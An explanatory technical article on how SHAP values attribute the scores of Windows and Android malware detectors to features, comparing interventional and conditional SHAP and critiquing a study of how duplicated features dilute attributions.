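# SHAP values as explanations of malware classifiers: assumptions, cost and disagreement with other methods

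## What SHAP calculates when it explains a malware classifier

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a number, called an attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for that input and a reference score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule for dividing joint earnings that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Security researchers apply it to malware classifiers, which score a file, an app or a network flow as malicious or benign.

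Explanations of malware detectors serve different groups of people. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 300 papers on explanation methods in security and classified 75 of them. In 58% of these, the explanation was meant to help the user of a detector, such as an analyst who wants to know why it flagged a file. A smaller group was meant for people who build detectors and want to check that they rely on meaningful features. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, call SHAP the standard tool for finding out whether a detector has learned malicious behaviour or only patterns in its dataset, but argue that it is not enough for this purpose.

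### What the detector takes in

A static malware detector never runs the file. A separate program extracts certain properties, called static features, and writes them into a fixed-length row of numbers, which the detector turns into a score. SHAP can therefore attribute the score only to columns of that row.

For Windows programs, many researchers use the columns of EMBER. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, published features from 1.1 million files in eight groups. Three groups need no knowledge of the file format:

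- The byte histogram holds the frequency of each of the 256 byte values.
- The byte-entropy histogram comes from a window of 2,048 bytes that slides along the file. It records in a 16-by-16 grid which byte values occur in stretches of low or high entropy. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and compressed or encrypted code has a lot of it.
- The string features summarise runs of at least five printable characters: how many there are, how long they are on average, and how often signs of a file path, a web address or a registry key turn up.

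The other five groups come from parsing the file as a Windows executable. They cover general facts such as file size, header fields such as the timestamp, target machine and linker version, the sections that hold code and data, the functions that the program imports from Windows libraries, and the functions it exports.

There is no fixed list of names for imported functions, so EMBER's code hashes each name into one of 1,024 bins, with another 256 bins for the libraries. Unrelated functions can share a bin, so an analyst who sees a large attribution on that bin has to check the raw file to find out which function is responsible. Imports take up 1,280 of the first version's 2,351 columns. The second version has 2,381 columns because it adds a group for the file's data directories, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022). *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues,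 2025) introduced a third version with 2,568 columns, including features of the digital signature and 88 columns for warnings raised while parsing the file.

Anderson and Roth trained a detector on these columns with LightGBM, software that fits many small decision trees one after another and adds up their outputs. The detector caught about 93% of the malicious test files and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign ones. They call the dataset relatively easy because they kept only malware that more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged.

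Android detectors often use yes/no columns instead. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) extracted eight sets of strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares the hardware it needs, the permissions it requests, its components, and the system messages it listens for. The other four come from the code and cover restricted API calls (calls to protected functions of the Android system), suspicious API calls, permissions the code actually uses, and network addresses. Each distinct string in the collection has its own column, roughly 545,000 in all. An app has a 1 in a column if it contains that string and a 0 if it doesn't.

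Drebin's detector is a linear support vector machine. It has one weight per feature, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains, so the largest of those weights already explain the score. For example, FakeInstaller is a malware family that hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends text messages to premium-rate services. Averaged over the family, its five most important features include the permissions SEND_SMS, with a weight of 0.84, and READ_PHONE_STATE, with 0.50. The scores of tree ensembles and neural networks are not sums of this kind, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Shapley's formula still provides a way to divide their scores among the features.

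### The Shapley formula on two permissions

Shapley's problem concerned players who earn something together and have to divide it. In SHAP the players are the features. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features. A coalition $S$ is any subset of them whose values count as known while the rest count as missing. The value function $v(S)$ is the score to expect from the detector when only the coalition's features are known. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

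$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is how much the expected score changes when $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The sum runs over all coalitions without $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction in front is a weight. If the $n$ features are revealed one by one in random order, it is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ are revealed before $i$. This is because there are $|S|!$ ways to order the features before $i$, $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to order those after it, and $n!$ orders altogether. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the expected score when $i$ is revealed.

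Now take a detector with only two columns, SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE. It scores an app 0.9 if the app requests both permissions and 0.1 otherwise. (Arp and colleagues would ideally have liked rules of this Boolean kind, but found them too hard to infer from real data.) The app to explain requests both, so its score is 0.9. For a missing permission, write a 0, as though the app had not requested it. This is the all-zero reference, and it gives four coalition values:

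| Known features | Row that the detector scores | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| SEND_SMS | 1, 0 | 0.1 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE | 0, 1 | 0.1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0.9 |

With two features, both weights in the formula are 1/2. SEND_SMS adds nothing when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{SMS}}=\tfrac12(0.1-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.1)=0.4$$

The same sum for READ_PHONE_STATE also gives 0.4. If the developer removed either permission, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 0.8, which is twice that permission's SHAP value. The value of 0.4 is the permission's share of the credit under SHAP's rule for dividing it. This share matches the effect of deleting a feature only in simple cases such as Drebin's linear detector, where, with the all-zero reference, the attribution of each feature in the app equals its weight.

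Lundberg and Lee justify the rule by three properties. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the attributions add up to the score, as 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9 does in the example. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input has an attribution of 0. With the all-zero reference, this holds for every permission that the app does not request, since replacing a 0 with a 0 changes nothing. With other background data, such a permission can have a nonzero attribution. Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a new detector as in the old one, its attribution must not go down. Suppose a retrained detector scores 0.3 instead of 0.1 when an app requests SEND_SMS alone, and is otherwise the same. SEND_SMS now adds 0.2 when it comes first and still adds 0.8 when it comes second, so its attribution rises to 0.5, while that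 of READ_PHONE_STATE falls to 0.3.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem, that the formula gives the only additive explanation with all three properties, needs a small repair. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that another method also has these properties. It always reveals the features in the same order and credits each with the jump in output when it is revealed. Their counterexample multiplies three features together, but the two-permission detector also works as one. If SEND_SMS always comes first, it gets 0 and READ_PHONE_STATE gets 0.8, and all three properties still hold. Excluding this method requires adding symmetry, the requirement that features with interchangeable roles get equal shares. Symmetry is one of Shapley's own axioms, but Lundberg and Lee had thought it redundant.

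Lundberg and Lee also ran a small study on whether SHAP values match human intuition. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to divide the credit for the output of simple models with two or three inputs. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods. This is some support for the sharing rule, but little evidence of how analysts would respond to an explanation over 2,381 columns. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of the cases they reviewed.

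### Two ways to treat a missing feature

The formula does not determine $v$, so it has to be chosen separately. The table above uses 0 for a missing permission. Some choice of this kind is unavoidable, because most models need a number in every column. Zero at least describes a possible app when the feature is a yes/no permission, but a row of zeros in a Windows program's byte histogram describes no file, because the frequencies must add up to 1. One alternative is to train a new detector for every subset of features, as statisticians have done for linear regression, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

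The usual approaches start from background data, a set of reference examples from which to fill the gaps. Interventional SHAP uses the value function

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[f(x_S,\,Z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $x$ is the file to explain, $x_S$ its values on the known features, $\bar S$ the set of missing features, and $Z$ a random example from the background data. In practice this means keeping the known values, copying all the others from a background file, scoring the resulting hybrid, and averaging over many background files. The all-zero reference is the special case of a background with a single example in it. Conditional SHAP uses

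$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where $X$ is a random file from the data distribution. In the simplest version, one keeps only those background files that agree with $x$ on all the known features and averages the detector's scores for them. No hybrids arise. On the other hand there may be few files left to average over, or none apart from $x$ itself, and Sundararajan and Najmi describe what happens then. If every value in $x$ is unique in the data, any single known feature already identifies the file, and all features get equal attributions whatever the detector does with them. Practical versions therefore smooth the data or model its distribution, which brings in further choices.

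The two functions can give different values even with only two permissions. Suppose the detector and the app are the same as before, and that of 100 background apps, 10 request both permissions, 10 request only READ_PHONE_STATE, and 80 request neither.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$(none) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| $v$(SEND_SMS) | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| $v$(READ_PHONE_STATE) | 0.18 | 0.50 |
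| $v$(both) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attribution of SEND_SMS | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Attribution of READ_PHONE_STATE | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The two methods differ most in the second row. Interventional SHAP sets SEND_SMS to 1 in every background app and leaves READ_PHONE_STATE unchanged. READ_PHONE_STATE is 1 in 20 of the 100 resulting hybrids, which score 0.9, and 0 in the other 80, which score 0.1, so the average is 0.26. Those 80 hybrids request SEND_SMS without READ_PHONE_STATE, which no app in the background does. Conditional SHAP uses only the 10 apps that request SEND_SMS. They all request READ_PHONE_STATE too, so the average is 0.9, and SEND_SMS gets credit partly because it predicts READ_PHONE_STATE well. Both effects matter more in Windows programs, where many features are correlated.

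Both columns are correct, and researchers call both results SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation, then simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent of one another, which turns it into the interventional one. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two agree when the features are independent. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, computed a further variant for decision trees with a fast algorithm. Sundararajan and Najmi could not tell from the paper which distribution of features it assumed, and Lundberg explained to them by email that it was the distribution that the tree generates.

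The uniqueness theorem therefore guarantees less than it seems to, because the attributions are unique only once the value function $v$ is fixed. Lundberg and Lee state the theorem for a given mapping from coalitions to inputs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a fixed value function among the theorem's assumptions. Each choice of $v$ has its own unique answer, and the two-permission app now has three: 0.4 and 0.4; 0.40 and 0.32; and 0.56 and 0.16. All three satisfy the theorem. This difficulty did not arise in Shapley's setting, where the game determines what each group of players can earn, but anyone explaining a detector must first construct the game by choosing $v$.

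Sundararajan and Najmi add that the axioms then hold for $v$ and not necessarily for the detector. A column that the detector never reads ought to get nothing, and with conditional SHAP it can get a good deal. Their remedy is to state the requirements for the model itself and to fill the gaps from one reference input, the baseline. Under minor technical conditions they prove that only the Shapley formula with this value function meets five requirements:

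- The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- A feature that the model never reads gets zero.
- Changing the units of a feature changes nothing.
- If the model's score never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature does not lower its attribution.
- Features with interchangeable roles and equal values, in the file and in the baseline, get equal shares.

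The result improves on the 2017 theorem because it ties the guarantee to the model. The analyst still has to choose a baseline. When no single baseline is compelling, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over randomly drawn ones, which is the same as interventional SHAP.

For malware, Mohseni and colleagues add to the decisions an analyst must make before calculating SHAP values. Besides the rule for missing features and the background data, the analyst must choose the players. Treating each of EMBER's 2,351 columns as a player defines a different game from treating each of its eight feature groups as one.

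### The rival methods

Other attribution methods also assign a number to every feature, so their output resembles SHAP's. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) divides attribution methods into black-box methods, which only submit inputs to the detector and record its scores, and white-box methods, which use the inner workings of a neural network. LIME, LEMNA and the general-purpose version of SHAP are black-box methods. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are white-box methods.

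*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which explains a prediction by approximating the detector near the input file. LIME makes altered copies of the input, typically by switching features off at random, scores them with the detector, and fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model need not reproduce the original file's score. If all four rows of the two-permission table count equally, the best fit is −0.1 plus 0.4 for each permission, which gives 0.7 for the app with both permissions, although the detector scores it 0.9. KernelSHAP, SHAP's regression version, changes the weights so that the fit must be exact when all features are on and when all are off.

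Guo and colleagues designed **LEMNA** specifically for security models. It fits a weighted mixture of several linear models, where LIME fits only one, and adds a penalty that can pull the coefficients of neighbouring features together, which suits sequences such as program code. Like LIME, it estimates which features matter near the file being explained, but it is meant for detectors whose behaviour there is too nonlinear for a single linear model.

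Gradient attribution assigns each feature the partial derivative of the score with respect to it, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. This measures how fast the score would change if the feature moved slightly from its present value. For a smooth version of the two-permission detector, $0.1+0.8\,x_1x_2$, the gradient is 0.8 for each permission when both are present. The two attributions add up to 1.6, twice the difference in score they are meant to explain. The gradient also describes a small change that cannot happen, because a permission is either present or absent.

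**Integrated Gradients (IG).** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead add up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

IG measures how much of the change in score between baseline and file accumulates through each feature when all the features move together. For the smooth detector with an all-zero baseline, IG gives 0.4 for each permission, the same as SHAP, but the two methods do not always agree. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi obtain 180 and 36 with IG but 170 and 46 with the Shapley formula and the same zero baseline, because the Shapley formula switches features on one at a time. IG also needs a model with gradients, so it cannot explain a LightGBM detector.

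Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed **layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP distributes a network's output score backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs, keeping the total constant. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out, SHAP depends only on the function that a model computes, whereas LRP also depends on how the network implements it. Two detectors that give every file the same score can therefore have different LRP explanations.

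## Correlated and duplicated features in Windows malware detectors

All the features that describe a Windows program come from the same file, so many of them change together. For example, a packer compresses or encrypts a program's code and adds a short routine that restores it when the program runs. The packed file usually has a flatter byte histogram, higher entropy and fewer readable strings than the original, and often has different sections and a shorter import list. A detector could use any one of these features to recognise a packed file.

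Mohseni and colleagues argue that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP handles correlated and duplicated features properly. They prove one lemma about interventional SHAP and three about conditional SHAP, and they regard their experiments on Windows detectors as confirmation. The lemmas hold, but the main experiment probably measures a change in the detectors as well as in how SHAP explains them.

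### Hybrids that resemble no real file

Interventional SHAP keeps the known columns of the file it explains and copies the rest from background files. The first lemma compares these hybrids with real files. Let $C$ be the known feature groups and $\bar C$ the missing ones. In real files the two blocks have a joint distribution $P(X_C,X_{\bar C})$. If one block comes from one randomly chosen file and the other block from another, the distribution is the product $P(X_C)P(X_{\bar C})$. The mutual information between the blocks measures how far apart these two distributions are:

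$$I(X_C;X_{\bar C})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(X_C,X_{\bar C})\,\|\,P(X_C)P(X_{\bar C})\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and positive if they differ. So if the blocks are statistically dependent, the hybrids have a different distribution from real files. Some hybrids may combine the byte histogram of a packed program with the strings of an unpacked one.

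KernelSHAP mixes feature values from different files. A detector was not trained on these combinations, and its scores for them may have little to do with how it treats real files. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of a dataset in which the third column is always the product of the first two. Filling in the third column from another row almost always breaks that relationship. They also describe an attack by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate illegally on real inputs but behave differently on KernelSHAP's mixed inputs, so that the explanations look fair.

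The lemma leaves open how far the attributions move. For a single coalition, the two value functions differ by

$$v_{\text{cond}}(C)-v_{\text{int}}(C)=\int f(x_C,z)\,\bigl[p(z\mid x_C)-p(z)\bigr]\,dz$$

This difference can be zero even if the blocks depend strongly on each other. Suppose a detector uses only the import columns, and all of them are in $C$. Then $f(x_C,z)$ is the same for every $z$, and because both densities integrate to 1, the integral is 0. The hybrids may be unrealistic in their other columns, but those columns don't affect the score. A difference arises only if the detector uses some of the missing columns, and its size depends on how the detector scores unfamiliar combinations. Mohseni and colleagues did not measure this difference, so their lemma gives a reason to be wary of interventional attributions but does not estimate the error.

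### Credit for columns that the detector never reads

A detector that reads one yes/no column can illustrate the three lemmas on conditional SHAP. The column records whether a file has a section with very high entropy. The detector scores files with such a section 0.9 and all others 0.1. If half of all files have one, the average score is 0.5, and the credit to distribute for a file that has one is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

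Suppose the dataset has three more columns that always carry the same information, and the detector doesn't read them. Anyone who knows one of the four columns can work out the other three, so the expected score is then 0.9. As the columns become known in random order, the expected score jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 at the first one and stays there. Each column comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 0.1. In general, if there are $m$ equivalent columns $R_1,\dots,R_m$ and the score is a function $g$ of $R_1$ alone, conditional SHAP gives every one of them

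$$\phi_{R_j}=\frac{g(r_1)-\mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]}{m}$$

The second lemma is that the credit of the column the detector reads shrinks towards zero as the number of equivalent columns in the table grows, even though no score changes. The result requires exact equivalence, which is a strict condition for real features. For example, byte entropy and string counts both respond to packing, but neither determines the other.

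The third lemma needs only a statistical association. Let the detector read column $B$ and not column $R$. Learning $R$ changes nothing if $B$ is already known, so $R$ can only earn credit in the half of the orders in which it comes first:

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

The fourth lemma follows from the same formula. Let $R$ be another yes/no column, present in the file being explained. The sign of $\phi_R$ depends on whether files with $R$ score above or below average, which can differ between datasets. If 80% of the files with $R$ also have the high-entropy section, their expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and $R$ gets half of 0.74 − 0.5, which is +0.12. In a second dataset where only 20% of the files with $R$ have that section, the expected score is 0.26 and $R$ gets −0.12.

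| Share of files with $R$ that also have $B$ | Conditional: $B$ | Conditional: $R$ | Interventional: $B$ | Interventional: $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% ($R$ always equals $B$) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 50% (no association) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.52 | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0 |

The detector and the file are the same in all four rows. An analyst with the 80% dataset would take $R$ as a sign of malware, while one with the 20% dataset would take it as a sign that the file is harmless.

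The last three lemmas are objections to conditional SHAP only. Interventional SHAP gives zero to a column the model does not read, because changing that column never changes the score of a hybrid. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already compared the two methods on a simpler model, whose output equals the first of two yes/no columns that always agree. Conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between the columns, while interventional SHAP gives all of it to the first.

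Adding a copy of one column can also change the credit of another column that is unrelated to it. Kumar and colleagues derive this in general, and a small example illustrates it. Suppose two independent columns $A$ and $B$ are each present in half of all files, and a detector scores a file 0.9 if it has both and 0.1 otherwise. For a file with both, conditional SHAP gives each column 0.30. If we add a column $C$ that always equals $B$, $A$ rises to 0.33, while $B$ and $C$ get 0.13 each. Together $B$ and $C$ get 0.27, less than $B$ had on its own. $A$ gains credit because it contributes 0.4 when it comes after $B$ or $C$ and only 0.2 when it comes before both. It now comes after at least one of them in two thirds of the orders, whereas it came after $B$ in half of the orders before $C$ was added.

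### How strongly the columns depend on each other

Mohseni and colleagues trained detectors on each of three collections of Windows files: EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, a dataset for studying how malware changes over time. They trained one detector with LightGBM and one with XGBoost, both programs for fitting boosted decision trees, using five random seeds. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

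| Dataset | LightGBM AUC | XGBoost AUC | Measure of dependence | Groups with the strongest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-2018 | 0.990 | 0.990 | Mean absolute correlation | Byte histogram, strings, byte entropy |
| BODMAS | 0.996 | 0.996 | Mean absolute correlation | The same three, more strongly |
| EMBER-2024 | 0.964 | 0.953 | Interaction information | Data directories, header, signature, imports |

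When several columns carry the same signal, two detectors can be equally accurate while relying on different columns. The accuracy of all six detectors therefore doesn't support the paper's inference that any later change in the attributions must come from the explanation settings.

For EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the researchers averaged the absolute correlations between the columns of one group and those of another. They found the cluster of three groups shown in the table, as well as weaker links to the section and header groups. This is good evidence that the groups are dependent, as the first lemma requires, but much weaker evidence for the exact equivalence that the second lemma requires.

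For EMBER-2024, Mohseni and colleagues measured interaction information instead of correlation. This is the information that two groups of features give about the outcome together, beyond what each gives separately. The largest values were about 0.20 bits, and Mohseni and colleagues treat them as a second kind of dependence, which makes hybrids of two files unrealistic. But two features can have high interaction information and still be independent of each other. Suppose that two header flags each occur in half of all files, independently, and that a file is malicious if it has exactly one of them. Neither flag alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it, so the interaction information is one bit. Yet all four combinations of the flags are equally common in real files, so a hybrid of two files looks like a real one. The EMBER-2024 groups very probably do depend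 on each other, since they too describe a single file, but 0.20 bits of interaction information doesn't establish this, and the figure can't be compared with the correlations on the other two datasets.

Mohseni and colleagues say these measurements verify the first, third and fourth lemmas, but the measurements test only the premise that features are dependent. Testing the consequences would require calculating SHAP values for a column that a real detector doesn't read and checking whether their sign changes from one dataset to another.

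### The duplication test

Mohseni and colleagues tested the second lemma in a separate experiment by adding exact copies of columns to EMBER-2018 and recording how much attribution the originals lost. With one copy for each of 20 columns, the total LightGBM attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061. The fraction lost is 1 − 2.061/4.08 = 0.495, and the lemma predicts 0.50 for two equivalent columns. The copies received 2.262.

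As the number of copies per feature group increased from 0 to 100, the loss of credit with LightGBM settled between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6% and a median of 44.3%. With XGBoost the mean was 37.9% and the median 28.9%, and the results were erratic. Some groups lost more than 80% of their credit, while others occasionally gained some.

The agreement between 0.495 and 0.50 supports the lemma only if the detector stayed the same. Mohseni and colleagues repeatedly call the detectors fixed, but they explain the results by how LightGBM and XGBoost choose splits, the yes/no questions on single columns that make up a decision tree. They say that further copies "enter few or no splits" in LightGBM, and that XGBoost is erratic because of how it breaks ties between identical columns. Both programs choose splits only during training. If copies enter any splits, the detectors must have been retrained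 after the copies were added, and the new detectors use the copies.

The way SHAP works on trees supports the same conclusion. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) briefly describes two variants of TreeSHAP. The interventional variant fills in missing columns from a background sample. The path-dependent variant is meant to approximate conditional SHAP. It follows the trees, and where a split tests a missing column, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. However, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the trees contain no information about columns they don't use, so this variant can't give those columns any credit. With a fixed detector, both variants would have given the copies zero and left the originals unchanged, so the loss would have been 0 instead of 0.495.

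Suppose the high-entropy detector's data gains an exact copy of its column. The fixed detector still reads only the original, but a retrained detector might use both equally, starting at 0.1 and adding 0.4 for each. The two detectors give every real file the same score, so the score alone can't show which columns a detector uses.

| Detector | Interventional SHAP: original, copy | Conditional SHAP: original, copy |
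|---|---|---|
| Fixed, reads the original only | 0.40, 0 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Retrained, reads both equally | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 |

The original feature loses half of its credit in three of the four cases. The lemma is about the fixed detector with conditional SHAP. With the retrained detector, the copy gets half of the credit because it contributes half of the effect on the detector's output, so an explanation that gave it no credit would be wrong.

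Other results also fit retraining better than the lemma. If the 100 extra columns included many copies of the same original, the lemma would predict a loss close to 100%, and about 99% for 100 copies of one column. Mohseni and colleagues explain the plateau at 40% to 50% by suggesting that LightGBM in effect uses only about two of the equivalent columns, which is again an explanation based on training. The lemma also does not allow for a difference between LightGBM and XGBoost. They reply that the lemma determines the mechanism and not the size of the split, but its formula gives the size as exactly $1/m$, regardless of which program fitted the trees.

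The total credit is less informative. The originals and copies together have 2.061 + 2.262 = 4.323, 6% more than the 4.08 before. The total would not change under the exact conditions of the lemma, but it need not stay constant when the detector is retrained. Even in a fixed detector that uses several columns, copying one can change the total for the pair, as the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$ shows.

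Mohseni and colleagues do not specify which variant of TreeSHAP they used, but they refer to a code repository called Malware-SHAP, where readers can check the variant and whether the copies enter the table before or after training. A cleaner test would keep the trained detector unchanged, add copies that it does not use as inputs, and estimate conditional SHAP from the data. Interventional SHAP on the same detector would be the control, with an expected loss of 0. Adding three copies per column instead of one should raise the loss under conditional SHAP from about 50% to about 75%.

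Even if the experiment doesn't confirm the lemma, it exposes a practical problem, because developers retrain their detectors regularly and the SHAP ranking can change each time. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) examines this problem in boosted trees generally. When correlated columns offer nearly the same improvement, tiny numerical differences decide which one the program picks. Each new tree is fitted to the errors left by earlier trees, so an early choice affects all later ones. Changing the random seed, the learning rate or the depth of the trees can swap correlated features in a SHAP ranking with almost no effect on accuracy. This may also be why the XGBoost results vary. If byte entropy ranks first for one version of a detector and a histogram column ranks first for the next, an analyst can't conclude that the detector has learned something new about malware.

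### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which value function is right for correlated features. Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional one with a causal argument. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. Entropy and string counts may be related in real files, but the detector's score depends only on the numbers it receives. Interventional SHAP finds the effect of one number by setting it without changing the distribution of the others, which requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

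*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treats conditional SHAP as the correct quantity and KernelSHAP, which assumes independent features, as an approximation that can be badly wrong. In one of the paper's simulations, with ten skewed features and an XGBoost model, the average error was 1.182 for KernelSHAP and 1.181 for the original TreeSHAP. The paper's best method reduced it to 0.199.

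Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations, in which interventional SHAP was more accurate. The two results don't contradict each other, because each group measured errors against its own definition. Aas and colleagues used exact conditional SHAP values as the truth. Janzing's group used linear models and defined the truth as each coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, which is the interventional SHAP value of a linear model. Neither simulation can show which definition to prefer. However, the error of 1.181 shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP can approximate conditional SHAP very poorly, so an analyst who wants conditional values for a LightGBM detector shouldn't rely on it.

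Using a conditional method instead of KernelSHAP can reverse an explanation on real data. Aas and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts and sorted the features into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most under their conditional method lowered it the most under KernelSHAP.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose choosing between interventional and conditional SHAP according to the purpose of the explanation. Their first case is a model that predicts the risk that a borrower defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. Conditional SHAP spreads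 credit to correlated features that the model may not use, and changing unused features has no effect on the prediction.

In the second case, the aim was to learn about nature. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated set and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it can credit relevant genes that the lasso dropped.

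By this standard, an analyst who asks why a detector flagged a file should use interventional SHAP, and Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model in most applications. Conditional SHAP is more useful for questions about the data, such as which properties go together with a malware family. It can also reveal the indirect influence of a feature left out of the model. Chen and colleagues used health survey data to predict deaths within five years from four features that did not include body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with the features in the model. Someone who removes the timestamp from a malware detector could similarly use conditional SHAP to check whether the remaining features still reveal the file's age, although a simple correlation analysis might work just as well.

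Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic and call the choice a catch-22. Interventional SHAP depends on scores for unrealistic inputs, while conditional SHAP requires a separate model of how all the features are related, which can be wrong. There is still no consensus. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard and leaves interventional ones aside, though Chen's group had recommended interventional values for most purposes six years earlier.

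### Grouping columns and other remedies

One remedy is to explain groups of correlated features together. Aas and colleagues calculated a rank correlation for every pair of features, clustered the features by it, and added up the SHAP values within each cluster. This helps when many correlated features each rank outside the top ten but their combined SHAP value would rank within it.

An analyst can also treat each group as a single player when computing SHAP values, which may give a different result from adding up the separate values. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, the separate values of $B$ and its copy add up to 0.27. As a single player they get 0.30, the value $B$ had before it was duplicated, so grouping them this way completely removes the effect of duplication. With interventional SHAP, it also rules out hybrids in which a column and its copy have different values.

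Grouping also has drawbacks on Windows files. Mohseni and colleagues measured correlations between EMBER's feature groups, so those groups are still not independent players. Merging the byte histogram, byte entropy and strings would remove the strongest correlations, but an analyst would then learn little more than that something about the file's content looks suspicious. Likewise, an analyst can't work out which function to look up from a single number for all 1,280 import columns. Positive and negative contributions within a group can also cancel out, and someone has to choose the number of groups.

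Another option is to estimate conditional SHAP values more accurately. Aas and colleagues tried fitting a normal distribution, fitting a more flexible version of it, and giving more weight to training examples that resemble the file on the known features. The weighting method worked well only with a few known features, so they used it when up to three were known and a fitted distribution otherwise. Their largest example had 28 features, far fewer than 2,381. More accurate estimates would not overcome the second, third and fourth lemmas, which apply to the exact conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions a compromise that calculates interventional values using only realistic hybrids. For malware, this requires a way to tell which rows could belong to a working program.

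Other researchers change the averaging. Frye and others suggested averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If $C$ is known to be only a consequence of $B$, then $C$ gets no credit and $A$ keeps its old credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows about causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) goes further and separates a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features, which also requires causal knowledge. It is hard to see what order to impose for packed files. The byte histogram and the entropy columns summarize the same bytes, so neither causes the other, and the packer that causes both is not among the features.

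*MinShap* (2026) addresses a different task, choosing which features to keep. A feature can add nothing once all the others are known and still have a positive Shapley value, because it helps in smaller coalitions. The paper replaces the Shapley average with a measure that targets this kind of redundancy. But that measure would be a poor guide to a detector with duplicated columns. Each of two identical columns is redundant given the other, so a measure that gives redundant features zero gives zero to both, even if the detector relies on them heavily.

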